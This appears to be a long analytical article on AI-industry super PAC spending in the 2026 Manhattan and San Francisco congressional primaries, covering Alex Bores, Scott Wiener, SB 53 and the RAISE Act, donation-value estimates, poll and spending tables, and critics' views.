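On other matters, the networks support some of the same politicians. Public First Action announced a $15 million project to support Republicans who had backed AI safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. The project featured four politicians, including Byron Donalds, whose campaign for governor of Florida also had support from Leading the Future.

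Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rules it favours. Campaign Legal Center counts it among the industry's big donors, and Citation Needed's *Public First* notes that critics suspect it of promoting policies that would benefit it. The benefit is clearest in foreign policy, where Anthropic wants tighter controls on advanced chips and action against "distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains its own model on a better model's answers. Both measures would hold back Chinese rivals. Mandatory safety testing would cost Anthropic something, but probably less than it would cost a competitor that currently tests less.

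Anthropic denies that it is seeking an advantage, saying that the rules would bring it more scrutiny and that disclosure duties should fall only on developers of the most powerful models. Exempting smaller developers answers the charge that it wants to crush start-ups, but not the charge that it wants an edge over OpenAI or Google. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for its July proposals, which called for civil penalties and for governments to be able "to slow or block the deployment" of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. That power resembles the ban Hochul cut from the RAISE Act, and a government could use it against Anthropic's own models. In a June debate, Lasher told voters that Bores was hiding half the story by not mentioning Anthropic's support (Fortune, 2026).

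### Dream NYC and You Can Push Back

Two super PACs outside the Public First network also supported Bores. In The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, Leading the Future's spokesperson did not distinguish them from the network, attributing the spending of five "dark-money super PACs" to "Anthropic and its allies".

Dream NYC was small and funded mostly by Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee. He gave $290,000 of the $402,510 it had raised by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Dylan Mavrides, of the trading firm Jane Street, gave another $100,000. By early June the group had spent $581,549, all in support of Bores. A government accountability group argued that Dream NYC's close ties to the Bores campaign raised concerns about illegal coordination.

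Chris Larsen, co-founder and executive chairman of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, financed You Can Push Back with $3 million on 10 April and $500,000 on 21 April, according to Follow the Crypto's *Chris Larsen*. The American Prospect describes him as an Anthropic investor, which gives him a financial link to the company but doesn't make the group part of its network. Both super PACs named these donors in public filings, so "dark money" describes them poorly.

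### The campaign for hard money

Bores raised $1.2 million in the 24 hours after he announced his candidacy, more than half of the $2.2 million he raised in all of 2025. About 170 donors giving the $7,000 maximum for the primary and general elections could have supplied that first-day sum. Three quarters of his donations came from outside New York State, in large part from wealthy AI safety advocates, according to Transformer.

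In late October 2025, while Governor Hochul was deciding what to do with the RAISE Act, Bores held a fundraiser that brought her re-election campaign $250,000 from software engineers and AI enthusiasts, a group similar to his own donors. Zeballos-Roig reports, citing The New York Times, that ethics experts called the arrangement unusual. Bores replied that he was "a team player" who had often raised funds for colleagues.

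On 20 October 2025, the day Bores's campaign began, Eric Neyman, who has written about political donations for several years, made a detailed case for giving to Bores. Writing for people worried about catastrophic risks from AI, he called this one of the best donations he had ever come across. His main reason was Bores's work on the RAISE Act. He also recommended Wiener, but ranked Bores slightly higher because he was more confident that Bores would keep prioritizing AI safety.

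### Neyman's estimate of what $3,500 would buy

Neyman gave Bores a 20% chance of winning and estimated that a $3,500 donation on the first day would raise that chance by about 0.04 percentage points. He reasoned that extra votes matter only if the candidate would otherwise have narrowly lost.

| Step | Neyman's assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 1,000 more votes would change the result | Bores has a 1.6% chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes | 1,000 votes add 1.6 percentage points to his chance of winning |
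| Cost of those votes | $300 each | $300,000 |
| Cost of one percentage point | $300,000 divided by 1.6 | About $190,000 |
| Extra value of first-day money | 2.5 times as useful as late money | About $75,000 |
| Reaction of the industry's super PAC | Makes donations about 10% less effective | About $85,000 |
| Effect of $3,500 | $3,500 divided by $85,000 | About 0.04 percentage points |

To get the 1.6%, Neyman guessed that Lasher would receive 35% of the vote, Bores 25%, and other candidates the rest. He then simulated many elections in which the shares varied around those guesses. Bores lost by less than one percentage point in 1.45% of them. Neyman expected about 90,000 people to vote, so 1,000 votes would be slightly more than one percentage point, which raised the figure to 1.6%.

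The cost per vote is the weakest figure in Neyman's estimate. He began with a rule of thumb of $100 per vote in a primary, admitted that he had no good source for it, and tripled it for this race, partly because advertising in New York is expensive. If the true cost was $600, a donation would do half as much good. The multiplier of 2.5 came largely from conversations with political operatives, who value early money because it attracts endorsements and may discourage rivals from running. Neyman thought there was an even chance that a percentage point cost between $40,000 and $170,000. At those costs, a $3,500 donation would add between 0.02 and 0.09 points. He also warned against scaling the estimate up to large sums, since $8.5 million would not make victory certain.

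By April 2026 he was much less optimistic about new donations, even though he gave Bores a 30% chance of winning. He expected $3,500 to win about five votes instead of twelve and to add a little over 0.01 points, or more than $300,000 per point. The last quarterly fundraising deadline before the primary had passed, so new donations could no longer impress potential endorsers. Outside groups were also spending so much that each further dollar achieved less. Large donations to the pro-Bores super PACs had therefore probably made small donations to his campaign less valuable.

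In one of Neyman's scenarios, the industry's super PAC spent about $2 million, but it actually spent about four times as much. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios that Bores lost by a few thousand votes. That is outside the thousand-vote margin in Neyman's calculation. A single election can't show whether 1.6% was the right probability, but Neyman was right that the race could be close.

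### Readers' objections

One reader compared the estimate with fundraising in ordinary House campaigns and thought it roughly plausible. The median winner in 2024 had raised a little over $2 million, many times the estimated price of a percentage point. Neyman added that votes cost far more in a close contest between a Democrat and a Republican, perhaps $2,500 each, because most voters there have already chosen a party. Manhattan's Democrats were choosing among candidates who agreed on a great deal, so more of them could be persuaded.

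Another reader doubted that Bores's election would help as much as Neyman thought. Neyman had guessed that having Bores in Congress would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by about 1 in 5,000, a number that depends heavily on Neyman's own views about AI. The reader objected that Bores had praised SB 53 in terms of winning "the AI race" and had called safety the pro-innovation position, so he might not support the much stricter limits that some of these donors want. Others replied that companies racing each other could cause a disaster that ruins the whole industry, so safety rules could help innovation too.

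The longest argument was about careers. Neyman warned that the Trump administration was probably holding publicly reported donations to Democrats against applicants for some federal jobs. He advised people who worked on AI safety and had no recent record of such donations against giving a small amount, such as $250. For a $7,000 donation, he multiplied the chance that a donor would want a government job by the chance that the donation would keep them from getting one. For a typical technical researcher, the result was at most about 0.3%, well below the 2% at which he thought giving stopped being worthwhile. For people who worked on AI policy, he set the limit at 1% and called the decision close because they were much more likely to want such jobs.

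One reader thought this too cautious, noting that JD Vance had become Trump's vice-president after publicly insulting him for years. Another replied that, according to people then working in government, officials did check whether applicants had supported Democrats. A third admitted looking up other people's donations. A donor worried about this could still give to Public First Action, which doesn't have to publish its donors' names. The career risk may explain some of its anonymous money.

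## Two sceptical views: company money, and voters' indifference

Some critics on the left deny that writing a frontier AI bill shows independence from the industry. They argue that money from any AI company compromises a candidate. In San Francisco, they accused Scott Wiener of weakening his own legislation and then accepting a reward for it. Other commentators think both networks overrate AI as an issue, because most voters choose a member of Congress for other reasons.

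### Chakrabarti's charge against Wiener

On 20 April 2026, Saikat Chakrabarti, one of Wiener's rivals in the June primary, wrote on X that the AI lobby was bankrolling Wiener because he had worked with it to water down California's rules. "As his reward, he gets a huge super PAC," Chakrabarti added, according to New India Abroad. He called the resulting law, SB 53, "practically meaningless". He said Wiener had cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, which the companies spend every 20 minutes, and had narrowed whistleblower protection until it was out of line with other industries.

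A company spending $1 million every 20 minutes would spend about $26 billion a year, which only the largest developers could do. But the $1 million fine is small even for the smallest company with full duties under the law, at 0.2% of $500 million in yearly revenue.

The whole charge holds only if Wiener weakened the bill because the industry asked him to, and if the people who asked were the same ones who later paid to support him.

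### What Wiener dropped and what he kept

SB 53 is far weaker than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 also lost several provisions in its last weeks in the legislature.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 after committee changes, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model | Yes | No | No |
| Shutting down a dangerous model | Developer must be able to do it | Developer must disclose whether it can | No duty |
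| Independent audits | Required | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Largest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who could change which developers the law covers | A new state board | The attorney general | The legislature, with advice from a state department |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
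| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The largest cuts came after the veto of SB 1047. SB 53 never contained the release ban or the state board, and Wiener promoted its lack of liability for the harm a model causes. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that he ended one social media message announcing amendments to SB 53 with "No liability". The weaker bill had better prospects. In Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047, said he was about 75% confident that SB 53 would become law by the end of September.

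Chakrabarti's examples come from the later changes. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Wiener had agreed in July 2025 to strengthen the bill by adding the audits and a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent threats. The printed bill did not yet specify a fine, so the $10 million maximum entered it that summer and lasted less than two months.

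In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed thirteen ways the bill had since become narrower "to address opposition concerns". Developers would send assessments of the models they use in-house to the state confidentially instead of publishing them. Cities could no longer pass their own rules on frontier models. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, only if someone died or was injured as a result. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, told the San Francisco Public Press that such a theft should be "a huge, huge red flag" even before anyone is hurt.

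Dropping the audits is the hardest change to defend. SB 53 was meant to carry out the recommendations of Newsom's expert group, which had called outside assessment essential because developers alone could not fully understand their models' risks. One late change did make the bill stricter, lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

"Practically meaningless" is still an overstatement. The main disclosure and reporting duties survived, and the law forbids developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risks. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that transparency requirements produce evidence for later laws. Tsalidis thought even a low fine was useful because companies would have no reason to comply without one. The computing cluster has had less effect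 so far, and it was still waiting for state funding in April 2026, according to Mission Local (2026).

### Who asked for the changes

Wiener negotiated with the industry. His communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the late amendments came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener talked with TechNet, a trade group which represents large technology companies and opposed the bill unless he amended it. When the newspaper asked who had requested each edit, his staff said they were "unable to answer these questions". Less than a week after the final vote, Wiener said he could not recall many of the details.

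The evidence of a reward is weaker. The Public First network, which wants stricter rules than SB 53's, put $500,000 into a group supporting Wiener. TechNet and the other trade associations that wanted a weaker bill are not known to have funded that network. Anthropic is the obvious link, since it helped with the bill and some of its executives and employees fund the network. But in July 2025 Anthropic published its own proposal for transparency rules, which mentioned a $100 million revenue threshold. The final bill raised the threshold to $500 million. Anthropic had little reason to ask for that change, since it exempted some of its smaller competitors from the full duties. What Anthropic wanted on fines and audits is not public.

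Wiener had also bargained this way before he ran for Congress. In 2024 he acknowledged that amendments to SB 1047 addressed concerns from Anthropic and others, as ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* reported. Critics in Tech Policy Press were already calling the bill "watered-down". Mission Local notes that he tends to work with technology leaders when he regulates them. In March 2026 he and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, promoted a bill to make it easier to sue technology companies worth more than $1 trillion for anti-competitive behaviour. Such a law would help start-ups at the expense of companies like Google. Wiener seems to look for allies in one part of the industry against another. But safety-minded donors had a reason to support him without any bargain, because he had written two frontier AI bills.

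Wiener's public replies mostly avoided the details of SB 53. When Chakrabarti asked in a debate who was paying for attack ads, Wiener mocked him for spending "his tech, hedge-fund money" on the race, according to KQED. Chakrabarti had given his own campaign about $4.8 million, so the retort had some basis, but it did not explain the smaller fine. At a hearing in September 2025, Wiener had defended the bill as "very light touch" and argued that a disaster would provoke much harsher rules. He later told Zeff, in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, that both his bills had helped start a national conversation about AI safety.

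Wiener has a better defence in what happened in New York. He made his concessions before his bill reached the governor, while Bores made his later, in negotiations with Governor Hochul, but their laws ended up similar. If Wiener had held out for the $10 million fine, Newsom might well have removed it or vetoed the bill again.

### Rivals who wanted a different kind of regulation

Connie Chan's campaign made the same charge after the primary. Her spokesman, Ian Krager, said Wiener was "bought and paid for by Big AI" when Wiener's campaign launched a chatbot that parodied her using Anthropic's technology. Gazetteer SF's *A parody Connie Chan chatbot is Scott Wiener’s newest tactic* later clarified that the Public First money had gone to an outside group and that Wiener's campaign had taken nothing directly from Anthropic. Wiener's spokesman, Joe Arellano, replied that Wiener had written laws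 that were a model for the country and "won't be learning on the job like Supervisor Chan".

Chan and Chakrabarti also disagreed with Wiener about what needed regulating. Chan told Mission Local she doubted AI was advancing as fast as the industry claimed. She wanted separate rules for AI in health care, education, entertainment and the workplace, with protection for jobs. She also wanted cities to be free to go further than Congress, whereas SB 53 stops them from regulating frontier models. Chakrabarti feared that AI could eliminate half of all jobs and wanted the public to own stakes in AI companies. Neither would have been satisfied with SB 53 even if Wiener had kept the audits and the larger fine.

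On data centres, both bill authors were closer to the industry than their main rivals. Chan supported a national moratorium on building them and Wiener opposed it, according to Mission Local. Lasher supported a moratorium in New York and Bores did not. A Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center found that 70% of Americans oppose AI data centres in their own area. A voter angry about data centres could reasonably see Wiener or Bores as the industry's candidate, despite his frontier AI law.

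Bores faced a similar accusation in a June debate, when Jack Schlossberg called his proposed regulation "a dream come true" for technology companies because it would give them too much control, Fortune reported. Bores replied that "Trump disinformation is coming from inside the party". Schlossberg's claim is hard to reconcile with the millions that Leading the Future was spending to defeat Bores, though people at a rival company did support him.

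### The campaign-finance watchdogs

Campaign Legal Center makes a broader argument that applies to OpenAI and Anthropic alike. It says a very small group of companies, executives and investors is paying to shape the rules for its own products just as lawmakers are about to write them. Other people with a stake in those rules, such as workers worried about their jobs, can't match the money, so politicians hear less from them. The spending also continues after the election through lobbying. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025, according to figures from the reform group Issue One in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*.

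Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, places AI within a wider change in campaign money. In *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs*, Claypool (2026) calls committees "corporate supremacist" if they put one industry's interests above any party or candidate. According to Public Citizen, corporations had already given $517 million in the 2026 election cycle, more than the $461 million they gave in the whole 2024 cycle. The cryptocurrency, technology and online betting industries supplied 57% of the 2026 total. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* attributes $60 million to large technology and AI companies, of which $50 million went to Leading the Future. These totals leave out groups that keep their donors secret, so they miss much of the money on the safety side.

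The two networks want different things from Congress, and some of their spending in Manhattan must have cancelled out, which complicates this critique. But two companies can disagree about a law and still crowd out everyone else. Michael Beckel of Issue One told Michigan Public that such spending helps determine "who is at the table" when legislators write a bill. The networks disagree about how much developers must disclose and whether states may add to federal rules. Neither is campaigning for Chakrabarti's proposal for public ownership or Chan's for a moratorium.

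The watchdogs show that the donors want influence and have paid for access to it. Neither the watchdogs' evidence nor SB 53's history shows that a particular donation changed a particular clause. Campaign Legal Center proposes fuller disclosure, stricter rules to keep super PACs independent of candidates, and an end to unlimited election spending by corporations and billionaires. These remedies would apply to both sides, though fuller disclosure would probably change more for Public First Action than for Leading the Future's super PACs.

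### The cost of refusing help

Supporters of the safety-aligned groups reply that a bill author who refuses their help will face the other side's spending alone. Anthropic gave this reason when it first donated to Public First Action, saying that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposed to stronger regulation and that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines".

The contribution limits support the argument. Bores would have needed nearly 2,300 donors giving the $3,500 maximum for the primary to match what Leading the Future spent against him. Few candidates can fund their own campaigns as Chakrabarti did. Chan, who pledged to take no corporate PAC money, had raised about $456,000 by April, compared with Wiener's $3.5 million. A candidate can disown a super PAC's help but can't really decline it, because the group spends without consulting the campaign.

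This is a better defence of Bores than of bill authors in general, because Leading the Future announced its plan to defeat him about three months before the Public First network began spending on his behalf. An author who isn't under attack has less need of such help, which still gives opponents something to criticise. The defence also doesn't answer the watchdogs, who object to a system in which a candidate needs one group of AI investors or employees for protection against another.

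### The case that voters barely notice

Adam Kovacevich, the trade-group leader, told Rogelberg after the Manhattan primary that he was "not convinced that AI is a top priority for voters." Polls that ask voters to rank issues tend to support him. His group, which opposed SB 53, would also benefit if politicians believed that voters don't care about such laws.

People with other interests agreed that the Manhattan race was not a referendum on AI. Axios wrote that the result "isn't a simple tale" of AI money getting its way. Some supporters of AI safety wrote online that two capable candidates had run a close race, and that despite the spending it showed little about voters' views of AI risk. Another supporter disagreed, arguing that voters were deciding whether wealthy interests could defeat sensible regulation, and that the narrow margin was encouraging.

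Ordinary local politics can explain much of Lasher's victory. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) described him as keeping the seat for the West Side, where he lived and Nadler had his base, against Bores from the East Side. It also listed OpenAI among the night's winners, so it did not dismiss the AI money. According to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, Lasher had once worked for Nadler and was endorsed by him, Hochul and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. He campaigned on housing, affordability and his long experience in Democratic politics. The Nation (2026) credited Bloomberg's $10 million in outside spending with helping Lasher hold off Bores, 39% to 35%. Bloomberg spent more than Leading the Future did. Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, finished a distant third despite his famous name.

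Housing was the main subject in San Francisco. Mission Local called affording a home "pretty much the top priority" for most residents, and the candidates disagreed about whether building more market-rate housing would lower prices for everyone. Israel was another divisive issue. Days before the primary, Mission Local traced links between the super PAC of AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group, and a new committee that had spent $475,000 on ads for Chan. Chakrabarti publicised the links, and online posts about them drew millions of views in a weekend.

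Wiener's campaign did not always treat AI regulation as his best subject. One of his television advertisements showed him feeding a giraffe, a play on his nickname among some Chinese-American residents. The chatbot that parodied Chan attacked her record on housing, public transport and police surveillance tools. In the spring, Wiener declined Mission Local's interview on technology policy, though he had agreed to one on foreign policy. Perhaps he thought AI would win him few votes, which would fit Kovacevich's view, or perhaps he did not want to answer questions about SB 53, which would fit Chakrabarti's.

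Lasher cosponsored Bores's bill, and both Chan and Wiener wanted to regulate AI, so voters who cared about AI regulation did not have to choose the bill's author. Bores's defeat in Manhattan is therefore only weak evidence of whether voters care about the issue, as a Wiener victory in San Francisco would be.

### What each view predicts

The two views lead to different expectations about the races, the polls and other politicians.

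| Where to look | If company money compromises bill authors | If voters barely notice AI bills |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | Bores loses support among voters who learn who paid for his defence | Votes follow neighbourhood and endorsements; AI advertising helps or hurts Bores mainly by making him better known |
| San Francisco | Chan gains as voters hear about Wiener's donors | Wiener does about as well as a senator with his experience and housing record would have done without SB 53 |
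| Polls | Voters distrust candidates backed by any AI company, even one that favours regulation | Most voters favour AI rules, but few choose a candidate because of them |
| Other legislators | They keep writing AI bills but settle for terms that companies accept | They have little to gain or lose with voters, so only fear of the spending would deter them |

Chakrabarti accused Wiener of wanting credit for regulating AI because he knew it was popular. If that is right, even a diluted law can win votes for its author as long as voters don't examine it closely, a possibility the first column leaves out. Company money could then weaken the law, and its author could still win the election.

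## Did the attack on Bores cost him votes or win them?

The attack probably cost Bores some votes and won him others. Leading the Future's advertisements gave some Democrats a reason to reject him, but singling him out also brought him national coverage and most of the roughly $19 million that outside groups spent to support him. He finished second, four percentage points behind Micah Lasher. The polls and filings don't show which effect was larger, but they are evidence against some of the more confident claims on both sides.

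### A field that mostly agreed

Eight Democrats were on the ballot. Lasher, a first-term Assembly member from the Upper West Side, had spent years working behind the scenes for Nadler, Bloomberg and Hochul. Bores had represented part of the Upper East Side since 2023. Jack Schlossberg argued that the party was failing to reach young voters and that his online following showed he could reach them. George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican once married to Trump's adviser Kellyanne Conway, ran almost entirely on impeaching the president. Nina Schwalbe, a public health scientist, attracted attention only near the end of the race.

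The candidates had few policy differences. Bores couldn't name one between himself and Lasher when The New Yorker asked, although Lasher wanted a moratorium on data centres and Bores did not. Much therefore depended on neighbourhoods and endorsements, and Lasher had an advantage in both. In 2022 redistricting forced Nadler, whose base was the West Side, to run against Representative Carolyn Maloney, whose base was the East Side, and Nadler won. This time Nadler endorsed Lasher and Maloney endorsed Bores. Erik Bottcher and Liam Elkind, who left the race early, also endorsed Lasher. Bores had strong union support, including from the city's teachers and its largest union of municipal workers.

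### From the RAISE Act to Palantir

Think Big, the Leading the Future affiliate that works in Democratic races, opened its campaign in December 2025 with an advertisement in which it warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on the advertisement, which is not much for New York.

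By late January the group had spent $326,000 on a second advertisement, this time about Bores's years at Palantir. The group accused him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency, City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) reported. Most of the Democratic candidates, Bores included, wanted to abolish ICE. Federal agents had recently killed two people in Minneapolis, and Lasher went there that weekend to join the protests.

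Bores's campaign sent cease-and-desist letters to Think Big and to television stations, calling the advertisement false and defamatory. The campaign said that he had never worked on Palantir's ICE contract, and that he had refused to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract he did work on. It also said that a 2018 patent bearing his name covered software for reading banks' loan records, not anything used by ICE. But his time at Palantir overlapped with the ICE contract, and the controversy over that contract began well before he left.

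Josh Vlasto, who helps run both super PACs, responded by demanding that Bores disclose everything he had done at Palantir and what he had earned there. But the network's own backers included Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder. Vlasto pointed out that Lonsdale had given to the Republican affiliate, not to Think Big. City & State doubted that this "technical distinction" would do much to counter the charge of hypocrisy.

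The switch from AI rules to immigration suggests that the network expected immigration to sway more Manhattan Democrats. It also makes the race a poor test of whether voters object to a frontier AI bill. A voter who turned against Bores because of Palantir was not punishing him for the RAISE Act, even though the act prompted the advertisement.

The attack changed the content of Bores's campaign as well as his reputation, as he kept steering the argument back to AI. In November he thanked the super PAC for its "partnership" in drawing attention to the issue. In January he called its donors "AI Goliaths" and said that the movement against them would start in his district. Neyman, who had urged people worried about AI risk to donate to Bores, had expected him to say little about AI, since few voters ranked it highly. By April Neyman thought Bores had arguably made it his main issue and was getting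 national coverage that House candidates rarely get.

### The supporting money becomes an issue

The Public First network and Dream NYC were already supporting Bores when Chris Larsen funded You Can Push Back in April. Larsen told Newsday his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats" to make examples of candidates. Since Public First also existed to counter Leading the Future, Bores would probably have had much less outside help without the attack.

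Bores's rivals used the help against him. In the 4 June debate, Lasher and Schlossberg both said that technology money was backing him. During one commercial break, three of the five advertisements were about Bores, according to Izaguirre (2026), in *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist*. In the first, Think Big called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests. The next two supported him, and one of them used a robotic voice playing a super PAC built to destroy him.

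Think Big had moved from criticising Bores for regulating AI companies to criticising him for having their support. Schlossberg similarly told Bores that he was in the middle of a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores replied that the dispute was between ideologies, not companies. All these messages rested on the assumption that Democrats would dislike a candidate backed by the AI industry, and none of the candidates wanted to be one.

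Candidates seldom spend a debate attacking a rival they don't consider a serious contender. Izaguirre thought the industry's spending had seemed to raise Bores's standing rather than damage it, and WYSU similarly concluded that the ads, mail and texts had mainly made him better known in a crowded field. Those judgements are plausible, but reporters can see a candidate's prominence much more easily than they can see the voters who decided against him.

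### The result

Lasher received 41,940 votes, or 38.9%, and Bores received 37,637, or 34.9%. Schlossberg had 10.9%, Schwalbe 7.2% and Conway 6.1%. Lasher beat Bores by 4,303 votes out of 107,890. Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters, about 2% of everyone who voted, had chosen him instead.

Lasher won the Upper West Side comfortably, as most people expected. He also carried many Upper East Side precincts that had looked likely to vote for Bores. Bores did best in younger areas, including Kips Bay and Hudson Yards. His losses close to home could mean that the attack worked on the people who should have known him best, or equally that older East Side Democrats trusted Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg, who all supported Lasher.

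The candidates did not finish in order of how much their own campaigns spent. Conway came fifth, although his campaign had spent $5.7 million by 3 June, compared with $1.9 million for Bores's and $1.6 million for Lasher's.

### Who spent what

Outside groups spent far more than the campaigns did, making this the second most expensive House primary on record. They spent nearly all of their money supporting or opposing Bores or Lasher. The table compares Transformer's early-June count with the best available totals for the whole race.

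| Group | Purpose | Early June | By the primary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Leading the Future network) | Against Bores | $4.17 million | About $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First network) | For Bores | $3.01 million | About $13 million for the whole network |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | $1.90 million | $3.3 million |
| Dream NYC | For Bores | $0.58 million | No separate total |
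| Stand for New York | For Lasher | Not counted | $10 million |
| Nuestro PAC | Against Lasher | Not counted | Nearly $2 million |

Michael Bloomberg was Stand for New York's only funder, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026). On 9 June, Stand for New York PAC (2026) reported a single purchase of advertising time for $803,662, almost seven times the cost of Think Big's first advertisement against Bores. Hell Gate's *Here Comes the Super PAC Tsunami* noted that voters would not learn until after the election who had funded the attack on Lasher by Nuestro PAC, which usually works to mobilise Latino voters.

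Published totals for spending on the race range from about $20 million to $39 million, mostly because journalists counted different groups. Sledge counted only the two main networks and reached $21.3 million, which matches the separate NOTUS figures of $8 million and $13 million. Lower figures of $10 million to $12 million for Public First seem to come from earlier or narrower counts. Rogelberg included the smaller groups supporting Bores, which brought the pro-Bores side to $19 million and the total to $27 million. City & State, citing Politico, put the pro-Bores side at about $18 million.

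WYSU reports more than $29 million from AI and technology groups. The extra $2 million is about what Nuestro PAC spent against Lasher, although that may be a coincidence. Adding Bloomberg's $10 million gives $39 million, which agrees with the total for all outside spending in *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026), taken from federal records. That is about $360 per vote cast. Bores said on election night that his opponents had spent over $10 million to make an example of him. They had pledged that much, but the filings show they spent about $8 million.

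By early June, Anthropic employees had also donated $186,000 directly to Bores's campaign, and employees of Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta had donated about $170,000 combined. These donations were roughly a tenth of what he had raised.

The AI groups spent more than twice as much helping Bores as opposing him. If every advertising dollar won the same number of votes, their spending would have helped him overall. But Lasher benefited from Bloomberg's $10 million as well as the attacks on Bores. Counting all the outside money that helped either man against the other, including Nuestro PAC's, Bores had about $21 million and Lasher about $18 million, which is close to even, and the vote was also close.

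### The polls beside the spending

Pollsters published ten surveys of likely primary voters between February and May. In June, Siena College polled voters aged 50 and over for AARP, which campaigns for older Americans. Interested parties paid for at least two of the first ten polls. City & State (2026) reported that Conway's campaign commissioned the survey in GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026). The local news item *2 Front Runners Emerge In Race To Represent UES In Congress* reported that the pro-Bores group Dream NYC paid for another. Honan Strategy Group (2026) conducted the April poll, and Emerson College Polling (2026) conducted the last of the ten.

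| Dates in 2026 | Pollster and known sponsor | Voters | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Undecided | Spent against Bores by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–9 February | Schoen Cooperman | 300 | 9% | 8% | 23% | 33% | At least $0.4 million |
| 22–25 February | Schoen Cooperman | 300 | 11% | 6% | 23% | 36% | Over $1.3 million |
| 25 February–2 March | GQR, for Conway | 500 | 11% | 11% | 25% | 33% | Over $1.3 million |
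| 26–27 February | Public Policy Polling, for Dream NYC | 608 | 20% | 19% | 18% | 30% | Over $1.3 million |
| 9–13 March | Hart Research | 404 | 19% | 14% | 22% | 31% | Over $1.3 million |
| 16–22 April | Honan | 300 | 19% | 28% | 20% | 23% | About $2.5 million |
| 6–9 May | Hart Research | 400 | 21% | 20% | 17% | 28% | $2.5–4.2 million |
| 11–15 May | Tavern Research | 910 | 20% | 16% | 17% | 28% | $2.5–4.2 million |
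| 12–14 May | GQR | 500 | 26% | 23% | 14% | 20%, with minor candidates | $2.5–4.2 million |
| 16–17 May | Emerson College | 425 | 20% | 22% | 11% | 32% | $2.5–4.2 million |
| June | Siena, for AARP (ages 50 and over) | 416 | 21% | 32% | 9% | 21% | Over $2.5 million |
| 23 June | Final count | 107,890 | 35% | 39% | 11% | – | About $8 million |

The two polls from the end of February show why the table shouldn't be read as a smooth trend. GQR and Public Policy Polling interviewed voters in the same week, but Bores had 11% in one poll and 20% in the other. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points between samples of that size, so the pollsters must have reached different kinds of people or asked their questions differently. The nine-point gap is as large as most of the changes one might credit to the attack.

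It is safer to compare polls from the same firm. In GQR's polls, Bores rose 15 points between early March and mid-May, from 11% to 26%, while Lasher rose 12 points, from 11% to 23%. In Hart's polls, Bores gained two points between March and May and Lasher gained six. So Bores rose while Leading the Future was attacking him, but Lasher, whom it was ignoring, rose by a similar amount. Both apparently gained from undecided voters and from the decline of Schlossberg, whose campaign had a reputation for disorganisation.

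The polls also miss the period of heaviest spending. The last public survey of the whole electorate appears to be Emerson's, five weeks before the vote. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) of 14 February listed $1.2 million for the year so far. Its 10 June report listed $6.5 million, and the group spent more than another million before the primary. The spending in support of Bores came later still. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) of 10 June listed $3.9 million. If that PAC did all of its network's spending on the race, the network spent about $9 million of its $13 million in the last two weeks.

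Lasher's lead over Bores grew from two points in Emerson's poll to four in the final count. A lead in a poll of 425 people can easily be wrong by six points, so the change means very little. The simplest explanation is that undecided voters split about evenly while the two sides tried to outspend each other. The attack may instead have taken several points from Bores and the support won them back.

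### Was Bores in single digits before the attack?

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which supports AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in the single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He credited the backlash against the group with bringing Bores so close to winning.

The first part of Calvin's claim is probably right, but no public poll confirms it. Leading the Future named Bores as its target on 17 November 2025, and the earliest survey in the table began on 4 February, after Think Big had run two advertisements. That survey put Bores at 9%, and he was probably not much more popular before anyone had heard of the dispute. Calvin may have been relying on private polling.

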